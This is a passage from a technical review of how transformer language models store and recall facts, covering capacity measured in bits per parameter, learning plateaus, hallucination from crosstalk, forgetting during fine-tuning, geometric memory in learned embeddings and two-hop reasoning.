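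The design of the network made little difference after 1,000 exposures. Models with the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs and GPT-2 models without MLPs all stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Attention can therefore store facts too, as in the attention-only network for subject–relation facts. After 100 exposures, removing the MLPs from GPT-2 models reduced the bits stored per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, and standard GPT-2 models stored up to 1.3 times as much as LLaMA models, mainly because LLaMA's gated MLPs are harder to train.

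Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had almost no effect, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the ratio to 0.7. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs. With 32 experts per layer, these models used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, yet ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter.

Training on other text can reduce how much a model stores. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, in this case biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The model still saw each useful biography 100 times, but it stored about 20 times less information from them than it did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did not reduce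 storage.

Marking every useful biography with a special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Crosstalk is one possible explanation. Each junk biography adds associations that later training never reinforces, and these interfere with the useful ones. The marker makes useful cues less similar to junk cues, which would reduce the interference. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

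### Why other studies find different figures

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-2 models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. They calculated the stored information as the total bits in the data minus the model's loss on it, and took capacity to be the highest value across datasets of different sizes.

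This count includes embeddings, which make up about 80% of the smallest model and 8% of the largest. The ratio was still mostly between 3 and 4 in both small and large models. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average ratio only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models used few of the extra bits.

Two differences could explain why this figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's. Every token of a random sequence counts towards the total, whereas a biography also contains sentence patterns that use some of the model's capacity but aren't counted. Training was also much longer. Each model saw about 2 billion sequences, so if the dataset were just large enough to fill the largest model in the comparison, that model would have seen each sequence about 57,000 times. On ordinary text, models began to generalize once the data exceeded their capacity.

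Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity in facts instead of bits. They trained models on a table of real companies and defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly; partly correct answers did not count. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, not counting embeddings. The trend implied that a model would need a trillion parameters, or 67 per fact, to memorize Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts, in 100 passes through the data.

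| Study | Data | What counts as stored | Embeddings counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Reduction in loss on names and attributes | Yes, for tokens in use | About 2 bits per parameter |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Reduction in loss on every token | Yes | About 3.6 bits per parameter |
| Lu and colleagues | Company records and Wikidata | Facts reproduced exactly | No | About 67 parameters per Wikidata fact |

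Other experiments have found different capacities per parameter. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), a two-layer transformer stored 2.9 bits per parameter, counting embeddings as parameters, when it learned a random table that assigned a number to every pair of numbers. With training limited to the embeddings and the output layer, it stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

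The amount of training alone can determine the result. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a pretrained model, and found that they store up to 2 bits per adapter weight. For some models, the measured capacity on the largest dataset was zero because training ended before the loss on any sequence fell below 704 bits. Lu and colleagues found that capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes over the data, so their Wikidata estimate for 100 passes is not a limit. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found that the required width grows only logarithmically with the number of facts when embeddings are trained. They attribute the linear growth in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning.

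Lu and colleagues also tested whether related facts share storage capacity. Learning both who runs a company and which company that person runs took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. An outer-product memory would behave the same way, because the product that maps a company to its director does not map the director back to the company. Correlated attributes of one company, such as its type and type code, did share capacity.

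### Three phases of learning

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model learns facts during training, whereas capacity studies measure what it has stored by the end. They usually trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million non-embedding parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people with six attributes each. Each person appeared about 32 times in the default run of 16,000 steps. They tested the model's recall of each person with sentence templates that had not appeared with that person's name in training, so repeating a memorised sentence could not help.

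The attributes contain about 3.8 million bits in total, or less than 0.1 bits per non-embedding parameter, so this model's failures cannot come from a lack of capacity.

The model learned in three phases. First, it quickly learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are. Its loss then plateaued at about 6.8 per attribute, the level achievable using these statistics alone, without information about individuals. Finally, the loss fell as the model learned each person's attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

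Earlier studies of language models suggest that recall in a trained model takes three steps. An early attention layer combines the parts of a name at its last token. The MLPs then look up information about that person, and a late attention layer moves the requested attribute to the position where the model predicts the answer. Zucchet and colleagues found that the first step appeared within a few hundred training steps. Attention from the answer position to the name was low at first and rose during the plateau.

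Researchers tested whether attention was delaying learning by restarting training from the same initial weights, but replacing the model's attention patterns with those from a saved stage of an earlier run. Patterns from after the plateau eliminated it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones, probably because attention at that stage favoured the words that identify the attribute over the person's name.

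This matters because the update to a memory matrix combines the error with the cue. The error arises at the answer, but the useful cue is the name, and little of the error reaches the MLPs that process the name until attention connects the two positions. The plateau also appeared when Zucchet and colleagues replaced attention with recurrent layers, which carry information forward one token at a time. The bottleneck therefore seems to be the connection between positions rather than anything specific to attention.

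### Why uneven frequencies help at first

When a few people appear more often than the rest, the repetition lets the model form the recall circuit sooner, and the circuit then also works for everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues drew people from a power law and found the shortest plateau at an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. At higher exponents, the model probably overfitted to the most common people.

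After the plateau, an uneven distribution becomes a disadvantage because the people who appear least often take longest to learn. The best fixed distribution is therefore more uneven when training is short or the population is large. Changing the distribution during training works better than keeping it fixed. With 128,000 people, a model that started on a smaller group and then switched to everyone reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained on only 83,000 people reached 97.7% on that group, but this amounts to 63.3% of the full population.

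### What the one-layer model predicts

The plateau closely resembles the one in Nichani and colleagues' simplified one-layer transformer, which also learns relations before subjects.

The simplified model also predicts the plateau's length. The weights for a subject grow at a rate proportional to its frequency, so doubling the number of subjects roughly doubles the time the weights need to grow. Zucchet and colleagues take the nearly linear increase in plateau length as support for a statistical explanation, in which the model must see several biographies of a person to discover that the attributes belong to that person. But the simplified model shows the same increase even when each update uses the full distribution instead of a sample. Plateau length alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the model lacks evidence or its small weights are growing slowly.

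The simplified model does not reproduce the benefit of uneven subject frequencies. Because it has a separate attention weight for every subject and its embeddings are orthogonal, training on common subjects does not help with rare ones. A full transformer can learn a general rule for attending to names.

The two models' wrong answers are similar only during the plateau. Afterwards, the language model gives confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data.

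### Confident answers about unknown people

Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people who were absent from the training data. For these people, the model could do no better than predict from the overall statistics. Soon after the plateau, its loss on them rose above the loss such predictions would give, which means that it favoured particular wrong answers. It was still less confident about them than about people in the training data, so confidence could help to detect such errors.

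Crosstalk can produce this pattern. Suppose there are 100 possible majors, and training has given each known person's correct major a score of 10 and every other major a score of 0. If the vector for a new name overlaps with one known name by 0.3, that person's major gets a score of 3 and a probability of 17%, compared with 1% if all majors were equally likely. If training raises the correct majors' scores to 20, that probability rises to 80%. Names in the experiment do overlap, because the 64,000 people have only 900 first names, so about 71 people share each one.

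Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more people in a network of the same width would bring the names' representations closer together and make such errors more confident. They did not test this or trace the wrong answers to particular people in the training data.

### Why new people damage old memories

Fine-tuning the model on biographies of new people quickly damaged what it had stored. Within a few hundred steps, its loss on the original people rose sharply, while it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The damage was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in the original biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial damage.

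Fine-tuning on people already in the training data did not cause this collapse. In one run, the model had learned about half the attributes of 120,000 less common people. Further training on them raised that share to nearly 70%.

Attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning on new people, which suggests that the forgetting comes from the MLPs. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the forgetting in a network without attention, a single MLP with 256 hidden units that had learned 8,192 random pairs. But this network was much closer to its storage capacity than the language model was. With 30 possible answers, the pairs amount to about 1.2 bits per weight, so limited capacity may have contributed to its forgetting.

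The update rule suggests how confident errors add to the damage. When a model spreads its probability evenly over many answers, an update mainly adds the new pair. But if it confidently predicts that a new person has the same major as someone with a similar name, the update also subtracts that major. Because the two names overlap, this directly weakens the correct memory of the other person's major.

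### The statistical account of hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains false answers without reference to how a model stores facts. No method can infer an arbitrary fact that is missing from the training data. The share of training examples whose question appears only once estimates how often such facts will come up, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

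For T training examples, let s be the share whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln T)/√T − δ

Here E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures poor calibration. Specifically, δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training data give to the answers the model considers likely. For birthdays, E is 364. If 20% of 10 million examples appear only once, the error rate is at least 15% minus δ.

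Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid errors but be poorly calibrated. The bound therefore applies to well-calibrated base models, before further training changes how they answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after that training because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

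The bound explains why a model must sometimes be wrong, but not why Zucchet and colleagues' model was overconfident. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100 majors would be wrong 99% of the time about unknown people, yet its loss would be no higher than if it predicted from the overall statistics. A model can be calibrated on its training distribution and still be overconfident about unknown people, because they never appear in that distribution.

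Two experiments could distinguish the accounts. One would vary the model's width while keeping the data and the number of exposures fixed. The singleton bound would not change, whereas wrong answers caused by crosstalk should become less confident as width increases. The other would check whose attributes the model gives to an unknown person. If crosstalk is responsible, those attributes should often belong to known people whose names have similar internal representations, and changing these people's attributes in the training data should change the wrong answers. If the model is only guessing from overall statistics, the wrong answers should not be linked to people with similarly represented names.

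Errors on facts that appear hundreds of times in training would also be informative, because the singleton bound does not apply to them. Kalai and colleagues allow for errors from models too limited to represent the data, and an overloaded memory would be one example. Both accounts can therefore be correct, with missing data setting a minimum error rate and interference adding to it.

### Learning to memorize faster

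Storing one set of facts can make the next set easier to store. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on one group of people after another, it learned later groups faster until the falling learning rate slowed it down. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found the same effect with unstructured data, using 100,000 random 100-bit sequences whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.

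A sequence counted as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. By this measure, the models stored 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, counting all the parameters in the model. This is well below the figure Morris and colleagues reported, partly because the rarest sequences appeared only about 40 times even in the longest training runs.

Rarer sequences needed fewer exposures. The number needed fell with rank k as k^(−0.7) in 12-layer models and k^(−0.85) in one-layer models, up to a rank that increased with model size. Since models memorize rarer sequences later in training, they must be storing more per exposure by then. A sequence at rank k appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k, so a 12-layer model memorizes it after a time proportional to k^0.3. To offset the sequence's lower frequency, the amount stored per exposure, summed over all training steps up to that time,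 must be proportional to k. The amount stored per exposure therefore rises with training time t as t^(0.7/0.3), or about t^2.3. For one-layer models, the exponent is about 5.7.

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced all the sequences halfway through training. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

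By the end of training, the one-layer models had forgotten the old sequences. Putting the old MLP weights back while keeping the new attention weights restored some recall of those sequences, which shows that the MLPs held much of the sequence-specific information. The attention heads had learned to read fixed sets of positions. A linear classifier identified new sequences from the attention output with more than 80% accuracy, compared with less than 50% from the MLP output.

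To explain the speed-up, Nguyen and colleagues built a model around a dense associative memory. The model's attention heads compress the bits seen so far into a short query. The memory compares this query with compressed versions of the stored sequences, applies softmax and predicts the next bit from the best matches. After a switch to new sequences, the memory's contents are useless, but the learned compression still works. In one version, the model was about as accurate on new sequences as on the old ones, even with the compression frozen. More heads carry more information about each sequence, which could explain why larger models memorize faster.

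Evidence from pretrained models is mixed. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of 200 documents in up to six passes, while two Llama models with 70 billion parameters memorized 47% and 67%. A model with 405 billion parameters learned more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, possibly because it needed different training settings.

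The dense-memory model also leaves out the crucial step of writing each sequence into shared weights by gradient descent, as a transformer must. It instead stores the sequence instantly in a list. The model can explain why a better query makes retrieval easier, but not how a single gradient update stores 100 bits without erasing what the MLP already holds.

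## Models with learned embeddings: facts stored in the token vectors

Most of the capacity limits so far assume fixed embeddings, so the weight matrices must store every fact. But training a language model also changes its token vectors. Each subject with its own token then adds d trainable numbers, which can store facts about that subject. The matrices only have to select the fact requested in the prompt. Researchers call this kind of storage geometric memory.

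### A subject vector with one block per relation

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives an exact construction, which can be illustrated with four cities. Their codes are Boston (1, 1), New York (1, −1), Chicago (−1, 1) and Denver (−1, −1). Jack was born in Boston and works in New York, so his vector is (1, 1, 1, −1, 0), which is the code for Boston followed by the code for New York and a zero. The vector for a relation is zero except in the last position, which is 1 for "born in" and 2 for "works in".

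For the prompt "Jack works in", attention adds the two vectors and passes (1, 1, 1, −1, 2) to the MLP. The MLP compares the last number, j, with the position l of each block and computes c = 2|j − l|. This is zero for the requested block and at least 2 for any other. The MLP then replaces each entry v of the block with

max(0, v − c) − max(0, −v − c)

If c = 0, the result is v itself. If c is 2 or more, both terms are zero, because v is either 1 or −1.

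| | Birthplace block | Workplace block |
|---|---|---|
| Jack's vector | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| c for "works in" | 2 | 0 |
| After the MLP | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

The sum of the blocks is (1, −1), so New York scores 2, Boston and Denver score 0, and Chicago scores −2. In the attention-only network of Nichani and colleagues, Boston and New York tied on a question like this. If Jack takes a job in Chicago, only the two numbers in his workplace block have to change, because the MLP contains nothing about him.

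For N subjects and R relations, random codes of 6 log₂ N signs differ enough from one another. The embedding dimension d is then 6R log₂ N + 1, which is 1,153 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. The MLP's width is of order R log N. Attention can also select the block, using one head per relation that copies its block only when the prompt contains that relation.

If no two facts share an answer, the vectors can be much shorter. An answer's vector can consist of a code for its subject followed by a code for its relation, and attention only has to put the two codes together. This takes 96 dimensions for the same numbers of subjects and relations.

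The block construction does not save storage. Choosing one of N answers takes at least log₂ N bits, and the construction uses 6 log₂ N signs, six times the minimum. It stores these signs in the embedding table, which has a row for every subject and therefore grows with N.

### What training finds

The same researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether gradient descent finds a similar solution. Each relation paired every subject with a different answer from the same pool of 4,096. With learned embeddings, the models recalled every fact for up to 16 relations once d reached 128, whereas with frozen random embeddings they needed d = 512 for 16 relations. The researchers tried only six values of d between 32 and 768, so these thresholds are approximate.

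The smaller model probably could not have stored its facts in the MLP. The facts for 16 relations contain about 690,000 bits, and the MLP at d = 128 has 131,072 weights, so it would have to store more than five bits per weight, well above the two to four that trained transformers usually reach.

The researchers also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations, and searched for the smallest d that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, each doubling of N added about the same number of dimensions. With frozen embeddings, d grew roughly in proportion to N when the MLP had 64 hidden units, and to √N when it had 4d hidden units. A lookup-table memory would be expected to scale this way, because the number of MLP weights is proportional to d in the first case and to d² in the second. The control froze only the input vectors of subjects and answers. The output vectors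 could still adapt, so the restriction was milder than in the theory of Nichani and colleagues.

The researchers ran three further tests of how the trained models stored the facts. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to the vector of its answer, then applied it to subjects left out of the fit. The facts were random, so the map could succeed on these subjects only if their embeddings contained the answers. The map was almost always right when the model had enough capacity. With frozen embeddings, its accuracy was no better than chance.

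The researchers also used the fitted maps to calculate the smallest change to a vector that would replace a subject's answer for one relation. They then checked whether the model gave the new answer and kept its answers for the other relations. Models with enough capacity usually did both. Small singular values in the maps added noise, so the researchers tried several versions of the edit and reported the scores from the best one.

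In the last test, the researchers froze a trained model and drew a new set of random facts. They used the linear maps to calculate subject vectors that would encode the new answers, then put these vectors into the model without further training. The unchanged MLP recalled a substantial share of the new facts, whereas accuracy was near chance in the models with frozen embeddings. The MLP must have learned a general rule for reading the part of a subject's vector that goes with a relation, because an MLP that stored the original pairs could not have recalled the new facts.

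### Errors when the vectors are too short

If d is too small for separate blocks, the relations have to share dimensions, so reading one answer also picks up parts of the others. This crosstalk occurs within a single subject's vector. For example, when asked where Jack works, the model should tend to name the city where he was born.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tests this prediction with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations.

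| Embeddings | d | Accuracy | Errors that answer another relation for the same subject | Median rank of the correct answer, on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% | 114 |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | 2 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

A wrong answer chosen at random would belong to the same subject only 0.37% of the time. At d = 48, the model assigned an average of 36% of its probability to the correct answer and 34% to the same subject's other 15 answers. Confusion with similar subjects was much rarer. At dimensions 24 to 48, in about 3% of errors, the model gave the answer for one of the subject's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.24% by chance and 0.5% with frozen embeddings.

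The pattern is much weaker with frozen embeddings at similar accuracy, but 39% is still about a hundred times the chance rate. A lookup table should also make some of these errors, because two cues with the same subject overlap, so the proportion of such errors is better evidence than their presence.

These errors are the reverse of those on the training plateau described by Nichani and colleagues, where the model's answers depend on the relation but not on the subject. They may be less common in ordinary text. All 16 relations here share one pool of answers, whereas in ordinary text a model that has learned which words are currencies can rule them out when asked for a capital.

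### Logarithmic width and linear storage

Basareh and colleagues measured the required width more precisely. They trained one-layer transformers on 45 to 49,920 random facts, built from three relations and 15 to 16,640 entities. Each entity had its own token, with the same vector for input and output. A model passed only if it recalled every fact for 50 consecutive training steps.

The smallest width that passed rose from about 3 to 19, and it closely followed

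d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

At the larger sizes, doubling the number of facts adds about two dimensions. This is consistent with the experiments in which capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, provided the parameter count includes the embedding table.

| Facts | Smallest width | Embeddings' share of parameters | Bits per parameter, without embeddings | Bits per parameter, with embeddings |
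|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The largest model has 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, while its facts contain about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters could hold no more than 148,000 bits, so most of the information must be in the table. Each entity's row has 19 numbers to store three answers of 14 bits each, or about 2.2 bits per number. The width grows logarithmically because the number of bits in each answer does. The number of rows grows in proportion to the number of facts, and total storage levels off near 2 bits per parameter, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found for invented biographies.

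Basareh and colleagues also tested a smaller embedding table. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, and the required width rose from 6 to 45. With 96 entities, the table holds only about a quarter of the parameters, so the matrices must store much more of the information. Even so, the model stores about 1.8 bits per parameter in total, compared with 2.2 for 9,216 entities. Adding layers increased capacity, but less than proportionally. With the width fixed at 8, capacity rose from 730 facts with one layer to 4,850 with 16, although the deeper models might have stored more with longer training.

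The logarithmic law depends on careful training. Basareh and colleagues tuned the learning rate, its schedule and weight decay, used every fact in every update, and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75. For symmetric relations such as "sibling of", the better-tuned models needed less width than for unrelated facts, while the less-tuned models needed the same width for both. Lu and colleagues' finding that a fact and its reverse take up separate capacity may therefore not hold for every relation and training method.

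The evidence for a logarithm also depends on the range of the data. For datasets of up to 6,240 facts, a statistical test could not distinguish the logarithm from a power law. Only the larger datasets ruled out the power law, and no model in the main experiment was much wider than 19 dimensions. A repetition with a newer design, OLMo-3, used at most 6,240 facts, and its results fit either law.

The main caveat for language models is that their vocabulary does not grow with the number of people in the training data, whereas each new entity in these experiments adds a row of parameters. Basareh and colleagues did not test whether the logarithmic law still holds for a table with a fixed number of rows. By the counting argument, it must eventually fail, because such a table would soon hold too few bits if its width grew only logarithmically.

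### Facts that form a graph

Learned vectors can also represent connections that never appear in the training data. Suppose the training examples link A to B and B to C, but never mention A and C together. In a lookup-table memory with orthogonal embeddings, the score between A and C is zero. If the model instead represents a link by placing two unit vectors 30 degrees apart, A and C are at most 60 degrees apart, so their inner product is at least 0.5.

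In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in graphs made of many equally long paths from one central node. They trained transformers on every link in such a graph, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also trained the models to name the first node after the centre when given the path's end point. Accuracy on the remaining paths was as high as 100%, in graphs with up to 50,000 nodes.

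With a lookup table, the model would have to trace the path back one link at a time, without having seen an example of the intermediate steps. This chain of lookups is very hard to learn from its end result alone, and models with frozen embeddings failed at the task. In the trained models, the vectors of a path's first and last nodes were closer to each other than to those of other paths. The model can then solve the task in one step by finding the neighbour of the centre closest to the end point.

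The same arrangement appeared when the training data contained only the links, so the path-finding task did not cause it. A lack of capacity does not explain it either, because on small graphs the same networks could store all the links with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer. On a small graph, gradient descent could also find the lookup solution in two steps, while the geometric solution took about a hundred. For sparse graphs like these, the geometric solution is not much more compact than the lookup solution. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore consider the preference for geometry an unsolved puzzle.

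They found a partial explanation in a simpler model that has only an embedding table and scores two nodes by the inner product of their vectors. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of links. Training pushed the embeddings towards the leading eigenvectors of A − D, which give nearby nodes similar values. This happened even when the vectors had more dimensions than the graph had nodes. The simple model's vectors were better organised than the transformer's, perhaps because a transformer mixes geometric storage with lookup.

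Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the lookup view sufficient for unrelated facts. Their experiments use symbolic graphs and small to medium-sized models, and they know of no clear way to separate the two kinds of storage in a deep network.

### Storing facts when the vectors are given

An MLP inside a transformer has to work with the vectors that the rest of the network supplies. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, asked how few weights it needs in that case. Their MLP works in two stages. It turns each cue into a short code for the answer, and a linear map then expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right answer. Each number in the code costs about two weights per fact. For M possible answers, the code needs a length of order ln M/ρ², so the whole MLP needs a number of weights of order

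N ln M / ρ²

For random answer vectors, ρ stays above a constant, and the total matches the information bound up to a constant factor. Nichani and colleagues prove a bound with (ln M)¹² in place of ln M.

Dugan and colleagues use a quantity ρ, called decodability, to measure how easily the scores can separate the answers. For each answer i with vector v_i, there is an output u that makes the smallest cosine between u and the differences v_i − v_j as large as possible. Decodability is the lowest of these cosines across all answers. If three answers have the vectors 1, 2 and 3 on a line, no output can make the middle one score highest, and ρ is negative. In experiments with a fixed number of facts, ρ explained more than 97% of the variation in the required size of both constructed and trained MLPs. The trained MLPs were about 20 times smaller than the constructed ones.

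Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, simplified the construction. They multiply two random projections of the cue entry by entry and store the answers in the last matrix with the Hebbian rule. A stored fact then contributes roughly in proportion to the square of the overlap between its cue and the current one. With m hidden units and random embeddings, the smallest margin is at least

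1 − C √(N ln N / (md))

where C is a constant. The number of weights therefore has to grow as N ln N, and clustered cues or answers increase it further.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that almost any MLP equals a Hebbian memory of its own outputs, once a change of coordinates removes the correlations between its hidden features. The theorem is useful for calculating margins. But it holds whatever the MLP has learned, just as almost any matrix is a weighted sum of outer products, so it is not evidence that a trained MLP stores facts in this way.

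A transformer may also fail to use a fact that its MLP has stored, because attention mixes other tokens into the cue and the MLP receives a slightly wrong vector. When Garcia and colleagues inserted MLPs of increasing width into a trained attention block, the MLPs recalled the right fact for every exact cue as soon as all the margins were positive. The complete model became accurate only at larger widths, when the margins were well above zero. Dugan and colleagues found that spreading clustered embeddings out more evenly let an MLP store more facts, but made its outputs more sensitive to small changes in the cue and the stored facts harder for transformers to use.

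When the embeddings are fixed, facts can be changed by replacing the MLP. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors with its fact-storing MLP frozen, then replaced that MLP with one in which 10% of the facts were different. The new model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines accuracy on changed facts, unchanged facts and rephrased questions. AlphaEdit, which adjusts the existing weights, scored 0.550. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, new facts required new subject vectors, while the MLP stayed the same. Gradient descent can therefore produce either kind of model, depending on which parts it can change. However, to train transformers that accept a new MLP, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the connections that carry a layer's input past it and hold some of the attention matrices fixed.

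### Are fixed embeddings a realistic assumption?

The main argument for the assumption, from Nichani and colleagues, is that the whole network shares the embeddings, so training cannot fit them to one memory. A token's vector also has limited space. At 2 bits per number, a 768-dimensional vector holds about 1,500 bits, enough for 150 ten-bit answers if it contains nothing else.

Names made of several tokens make it harder to store facts in token vectors. Many people share a first name, so the vector for "Anya" cannot encode where a particular Anya was born, and the model must first combine the parts of her full name. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* suggests that vectors in the middle layers could then hold the person's facts in the form that the theory describes. Probes of pretrained models can test this. But the weights of earlier layers would have to produce those vectors, so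 the facts would still take up capacity in the weight matrices. Embeddings also make up only a small share of a large model's parameters, which leaves most of the storage to the rest of the network.

Training adjusts the embeddings and the matrices together, so the embeddings are not random. The experiments show how much capacity a small model loses when its embeddings are frozen. The limit of about d² pairs is therefore best read as a limit on one matrix whose input and output vectors are already fixed, not on how many facts the whole model can learn.

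Designers can also give a model more vectors in which to store facts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a module with a large table of vectors for short sequences of tokens, and scales it to a model with 27 billion parameters. A name such as "Alexander the Great" can have its own vector, although its words also appear in other names. The module finds a sequence's row in the table by hashing, a fixed calculation that turns the sequence into a row number. Each lookup reads only a few rows, so the table can grow without a matching increase in computation. The stored vector is the same wherever the sequence appears, so the model uses the surrounding text to set how much of it to add.

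## Combining stored facts: the two-hop task

Answering the question "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?" takes two facts. The author was Mary Shelley, and her mother was Mary Wollstonecraft. Looking up each fact is one hop, so this is a two-hop question. A language model can store both facts and still get the answer wrong if it has to reply without first writing down the author's name.

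### Why one table is not enough

Suppose a single layer stores both facts in its MLP, using the lookup that Nichani and colleagues constructed. The cue combines "Frankenstein", "author" and "mother", and a stored fact contributes much only if both its subject and its relation match the cue. The fact about the author of *Frankenstein* matches on both, so the layer returns Mary Shelley. The fact about her mother matches only on the relation, because Mary Shelley's name appears in the layer's output but not in the cue. It therefore contributes no more than a fact about anyone else's mother.

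A second layer receives Mary Shelley's vector, but it can retrieve her mother only if its weights contain that fact. The fact has to be in a later layer to answer "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?" and in an earlier one to answer "Who was the husband of Mary Shelley's mother?" A transformer that can answer every two-hop question this way needs two copies of nearly every fact. A network that fed its output back through the same weights, as a Hopfield network does, could store each fact once.

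*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) compares how much information a model must store under this solution and two alternatives. The table applies the paper's formulas to N people with R relations each, where every answer is another person.

| What the model stores | Bits | N = 1,000, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | NR log₂ N | 100,000 |
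| Each fact twice | 2NR log₂ N | 200,000 |
| The answer to every two-hop question | NR² log₂ N | 1,000,000 |

At 2 bits per parameter, these take about 50,000, 100,000 and 500,000 parameters. Storing two copies takes far fewer parameters than storing a separate entry for every question, and the advantage grows with the number of relations.

The second copy must also be retrievable using the result of the first lookup. In an outer-product memory, the first lookup returns the output vector for Mary Shelley. But a model that learned about her mother from sentences about Mary Shelley has stored that fact under the input vector for her name. If the two vectors are unrelated, the second lookup fails even when the fact is in a later layer.

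### What counting can prove

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* extends its analysis of single facts to questions with k hops. Each of R relations matches N subjects one-to-one with N answers, and every answer is also a subject. This allows (N!)^R different sets of facts, of which at most N! can give the same answers to all k-hop questions. A model that answers directly must therefore be able to represent at least (N!)^(R−1) different sets of answers. If its attention and MLP weights contain W bits and each token's embedding contains D bits, then

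W + ND + RD ≥ (R − 1) N log₂(N/e), where e ≈ 2.718

For 1,024 subjects and four relations, the right-hand side is about 26,300 bits. The embeddings alone can store this much at 26 bits each. The inequality does not include the number of hops, so it cannot show that a model needs two copies. That conclusion depends on the layers having separate weights.

A second inequality does depend on k. Take p subjects whose chains of facts never overlap, where p is N/(2R^(2k)) rounded down. Each subject is the start of R^k questions, and their answers can vary almost independently, so

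W + pD + RD ≥ p R^k (log₂ N − 1)

If an embedding is too short to hold the answers to all R^k questions about its subject, the model's other weights must store the rest. But the inequality is weak at realistic sizes. With a million subjects, ten relations and two hops, embeddings of about 1,600 bits satisfy both inequalities by themselves, and each GPT-2 embedding has 768 numbers, or more than 12,000 bits at 16-bit precision. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a model of that size must store anything in its other weights, or whether training can find a solution that stores all the answers in the embeddings.

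### Two ways to answer directly, and one way around the problem

The same paper gives two constructions that answer directly, both with one layer per hop. The first stores every fact in the MLP of each layer, with one hidden unit for each subject–relation pair. In the first layer, attention fetches "author", which activates the unit for *Frankenstein* and "author", and the layer replaces *Frankenstein* with Mary Shelley as the subject. The second layer does the same with "mother", using its own copy of the facts.

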